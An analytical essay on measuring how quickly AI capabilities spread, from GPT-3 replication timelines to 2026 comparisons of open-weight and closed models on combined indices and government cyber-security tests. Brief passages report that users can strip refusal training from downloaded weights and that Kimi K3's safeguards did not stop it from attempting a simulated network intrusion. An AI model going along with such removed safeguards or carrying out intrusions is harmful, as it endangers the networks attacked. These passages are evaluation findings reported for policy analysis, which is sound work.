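Money and skill can partly replace each other. Rethink Priorities estimates that in 2022 only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 with a total compute budget of about $2 million, because doing so required very efficient training and almost no failed runs. With about $10 million, a developer could have afforded more failures and would have needed only about four people with two years' combined experience of training large models. The cost of the final run also understates what the first developer spent. Including experiments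 and failed attempts, OpenAI's compute for GPT-3 cost an estimated $49 million, about four times as much as the final run.

A serious problem with this measure is that finishing a run depends on willingness as well as ability. Rethink Priorities concludes that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, text and chips they needed before GPT-3 appeared, but did not realize how useful such models would be or how predictable the benefits of scale were. If that is right, Gopher's training date reflects when DeepMind decided to build a large model, and DeepMind could have built one earlier. The date of a finished run therefore shows only that a developer had the ability by then. It is a better guide for groups like EleutherAI, which wanted a model of GPT-3's size but could not get enough chips.

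### Who had the capability

Scores from tests run under shared conditions are the right measure of who had a model as good as GPT-3. Under those conditions, developers can't choose which tests to run or how to word the prompts. Those choices mattered, since HELM ranked Jurassic-1 and GLM-130B lower than their developers' own results had suggested. Training compute isn't enough to tell which models were as good, because DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same amount and Chinchilla was much better.

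Testing models under equal conditions may still be unfair, since in HELM the format of the questions alone could decide which of two models looked better. Evaluators can reduce this problem by testing each model in several formats and using its best result, but this takes more runs and favours models that do well only with a particular wording.

Delay is harder to fix. HELM came out about two and a half years after GPT-3's paper and did not include Gopher. In 2021, anyone who needed to know which developers had caught up had to rely on the developers' own reports.

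### Who could use or misuse it

Access is the best measure of who could use a model, because using one takes far fewer resources than building one. Rethink Priorities estimated that using BLOOM to write as much text as 1% of all tweets for a year would cost $160,000 for computing and $250,000 for the labour of ten software and machine-learning engineers. Even the largest deployment it considered viable would use about 20% as much compute as developing the model (90% interval 10 to 68%). An organisation that could not have trained such a model could therefore still use one to run a large disinformation campaign.

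For misuse, the type of access matters as well as the date, because a developer that releases the weights can no longer monitor requests or ban users. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer cannot regain this control and that users can often remove the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. By this standard, OPT-175B's release in May 2022 and BLOOM's in July 2022 matter more than Jurassic-1's paid service in August 2021.

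However, an access date doesn't show whether the model can do anything harmful. That depends on an absolute level of ability, such as being able to break into a company's network without help. Once a downloadable model reaches that level, it is dangerous whether the best private model is four months or two years ahead. A study of misuse therefore needs both the access date and the model's score on the harmful task.

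### How much time withholding bought

OpenAI published GPT-3's method but withheld its weights, so the effects of the two decisions need to be measured separately. For the method, the useful measure is the time between OpenAI finishing GPT-3's training and another developer finishing an equal model. A competitor with its own equal model is no longer held back by OpenAI's secrecy, even if it hasn't announced the model. Gopher is the first model known to have equaled GPT-3, and it finished training 14 months after GPT-3 did. OpenAI kept the method secret for about the first seven of those months, then published it.

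The delay from withholding GPT-3's weights depended on who wanted them. DeepMind had its own model seven months after GPT-3's paper, so the lack of weights could have delayed it by no more than that. Academics who wanted to study the internals of a similar model had to wait two years for OPT-175B.

All these lags record what happened, so they can't show what would have happened if OpenAI had not published GPT-3. DeepMind had begun scaling up its language models before GPT-3's paper came out, so it might have finished Gopher in December 2020 anyway. Rethink Priorities guesses that if OpenAI had never published GPT-3 and its work on scaling laws, another developer would have discovered one or the other after about 6 months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months.

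Its estimates for smaller pieces of knowledge are shorter.

| What other developers published or withheld | Estimated effect | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's training settings, published | Saved EleutherAI 1 month | 0 to 3 months |
| Open-source training code, missing | Delayed EleutherAI 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
| Open-source training code, missing | Delayed Meta AI 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
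| Large training texts and the code to process them, missing | Delayed EleutherAI 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |

These are one researcher's judgements, but they suggest that secrecy about code explains little of Meta AI's two-year lag. Cottier estimates that the OPT-175B project took 78 days from its start to a trained model. Most of the two years had therefore passed before Meta AI began the project, and a study that attributed the whole lag to OpenAI's secrecy would greatly exaggerate its effect.

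### Cottier's timeline under other measures

Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities gives three main intervals for the spread of GPT-3's capabilities. DeepMind finished training a better model after 7 months, the first rivals over his compute threshold appeared after 12, and Meta AI published a replication after 23. The 16 months between the better model and the replication therefore run from a training date to a publication date. The gap is 13 months if both models are dated by training and only 5 if both are dated by publication, so much of it comes from DeepMind's year-long delay in publishing.

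The claim that DeepMind quickly built a better model than GPT-3 is well supported. Gopher scored much higher on academic questions. The 14 months between the ends of the two training runs are a fairer measure of DeepMind's speed than the 7-month figure. The claim does not hold for access, because outsiders never got to use Gopher.

The 12-month figure is the weakest. Rethink Priorities says that other developers produced GPT-3-like models "as early as May 2021", but it counts Gopher among those models and dates it to December 2020. The figure therefore makes sense only for public announcements, where it refers to Naver's HyperCLOVA. By the usual rule of 6 operations per parameter per token, a model with 204 billion parameters passes Cottier's threshold of 10^23 FLOP if it processes at least

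10^23 / (6 × 204 × 10^9) ≈ 82 billion tokens.

HyperCLOVA may well have processed that many tokens, but Naver's paper covers a model with 82 billion parameters, which would need about 203 billion tokens to reach the threshold. If HyperCLOVA doesn't count, the first announced rival over the threshold is either PanGu-α at 11 months or Jurassic-1 at 15, depending on PanGu-α's token count.

The date of the replication changes less, from 20 to 27 months, but whether it counts as a replication depends on Cottier's 2% margin.

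One of his broader conclusions holds whichever measure is used. Rethink Priorities is 85% confident that in the two years after GPT-3's paper, the only developers to produce publicly known models like it were machine-learning companies with more than $10 million and partnerships that included such a company. All seven developers in the first table fit this description. The definition somewhat favors the conclusion, since requiring 10^23 FLOP excludes most developers with little money, but even a much looser requirement would add only EleutherAI's smaller and weaker model.

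### Matching scores on a combined index

The leading developers of 2026 disclose too little for anyone to repeat most of these comparisons. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, lists no training compute for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and labels its figure for GPT-5 "speculative". Researchers therefore mainly use test scores to measure lag. Most of their studies compare open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service.

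They first have to combine many tests into one number, even though no model has taken all of them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes a simple way to do this in its evaluation of the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026). It borrows a method from school examinations that gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each question j a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model answers correctly is

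p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and one whose ability is 1.1 higher has a 75% chance. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Because the fit accounts for the difficulty of each question, a model isn't penalized for taking harder tests. CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on any question are about 14 times higher. On a question that DeepSeek V4 Pro gets right half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time.

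Epoch AI uses scores on its own Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to estimate how many months open models lag behind closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available, found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better, and counted the days since. The lag averaged four months, compared with three months in its earlier estimate for January 2023 to October 2025 (Epoch AI).

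For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on the index. That is between the scores of two closed models, GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released on 18 November 2025). If these were the only models, closed models would have passed Kimi K2.6's level in November, and the gap on its release day would be five months. The gap would then grow by a day every day until a better open model came out.

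The result depends on what counts as level, just as it did for OPT-175B. Epoch AI resampled the test scores many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these trials. Under this generous rule, Kimi K2.6's score is uncertain enough that the model might also count as level with the leading models of December 2025. The gap would then start on 5 February 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models, and would be only two and a half months. When Epoch AI required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average gap rose from four months to six.

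The average difference in ability was 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart. The four-month and eight-month figures can differ because closed models improve in jumps, but "four months behind" is still the low end of what the same data can support.

### Tests by governments

CAISI, which chose its tests before it saw the results, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind American models. Its overall ability was about that of GPT-5, but on the tests that DeepSeek had chosen and reported, it looked about as capable as American models that were only two months old. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored between 96% and 97% on three sets of mathematics problems, close to GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

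A July 2026 report from UK AISI compared the computer-security skills of open and closed models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and on simulated company networks where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched a closed model from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from almost seven months earlier on the simulated networks. UK AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the lag appears to have shrunk.

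UK AISI warns that these tests don't support conclusions about other abilities. It also says the result doesn't predict whether open models will soon match the large jumps that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. This second limit applies to every figure of this kind, because researchers can say how long open models took to reach a past level of closed-model ability, but can only forecast how long they will take to reach that of today's best closed models.

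Another American evaluation shows how much it matters which skills are tested. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from six months earlier, and its security skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, from four months earlier. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on CAISI's unpublished programming test it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

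In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that open models were 6 to 7 months behind in computer security, with GLM-5.3 the best of them. This is the newest estimate, and it is longer than UK AISI's four months on short tasks. The choice of tests, the later date or both could explain the difference.

| Estimate | Model | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models | Combined index | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
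| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine tests in five fields | 8 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own selection | 2 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | 6 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short security tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | almost 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Computer security | 6 to 7 |

### Whether the gap is really longer or shorter

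Epoch AI gives two reasons why its four-month estimate may be too short. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. The leading closed developers also don't always release their best models, and the index leaves out models that outsiders can't test. CAISI's two results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, two months and eight months, fit the first reason, although the tests differed in subject as well as in secrecy.

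A model can also match another's score without being as useful. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used DeepSeek R1, the open model that caused a sensation in January 2025, for economically valuable work. But they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. If they are right, open models took much longer to become commercially useful than their scores suggested, and the gap in usefulness has since narrowed.

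Other observers think the usual estimates of the lag are too long. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) wrote that Moonshot AI's July model had "all but erased" the American lead, and cited its first-rate results in web page-building tests. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who argued that it had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag.

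Security tests by the British and American governments, however, found Kimi K3 behind the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 tests of exploiting software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best models did so in 20 on average. These results are preliminary and don't give a lag in months. Kimi K3 could still be among the best at making web pages, but the results contradict a general claim that the American lead has vanished.

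The same tests show that the lag isn't the only thing that matters for misuse. Kimi K3 completed the entire simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. A model well behind the leaders can therefore already break into a small, poorly defended network.

### How far the GPT-3 case carries over

Comparing test scores corrects the main fault of the 2021 parameter comparisons, because it gives developers no credit for size alone. An undertrained model like PanGu-α would count only if it scored well enough, and a small, well-trained one like LLaMA-13B could not be excluded for using too little compute. The method also works when developers disclose neither parameter count nor training compute. Judging Kimi K3 by its 2.8 trillion parameters would again give credit for size alone.

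Most of the faults in the developers' reports of 2021 remain, though. DeepSeek's choice of tests made its model look six months closer to the leaders than CAISI's choice did. Prompts still affect scores too. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, and the scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. Public test questions can still end up in training data, and evaluators still can't test models that developers keep private, as with Gopher in 2021.

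These studies also measure the time from one release to another, so unequal delays before release distort the comparison, as they do in the papers on GPT-3 and its rivals. If closed developers spend longer testing their models before release, open developers look closer than they are. Developers seldom disclose these delays, so a release gap is better evidence of when people could use a capability than of when a rival could build it.

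Cottier asked how long individual companies took to match OpenAI, while Epoch AI asks how long it takes for a closed model's ability to become available for download. The second question is about access. A company could match the leader without releasing its model for download, as DeepMind did in 2021.

OPT-175B's 23 months and Epoch AI's four months don't show that capabilities now spread almost six times faster, because the two figures are based on different tests and different rules for what counts as catching up, and the first depends on one borderline model. A better comparison is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open models took more than a year to match it on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. Together with the 2026 estimates, this suggests that the wait for downloadable models has become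 shorter, probably by half or more. It is unclear how much of that comes from rivals learning faster, because more of the developers able to build such models now release the weights.
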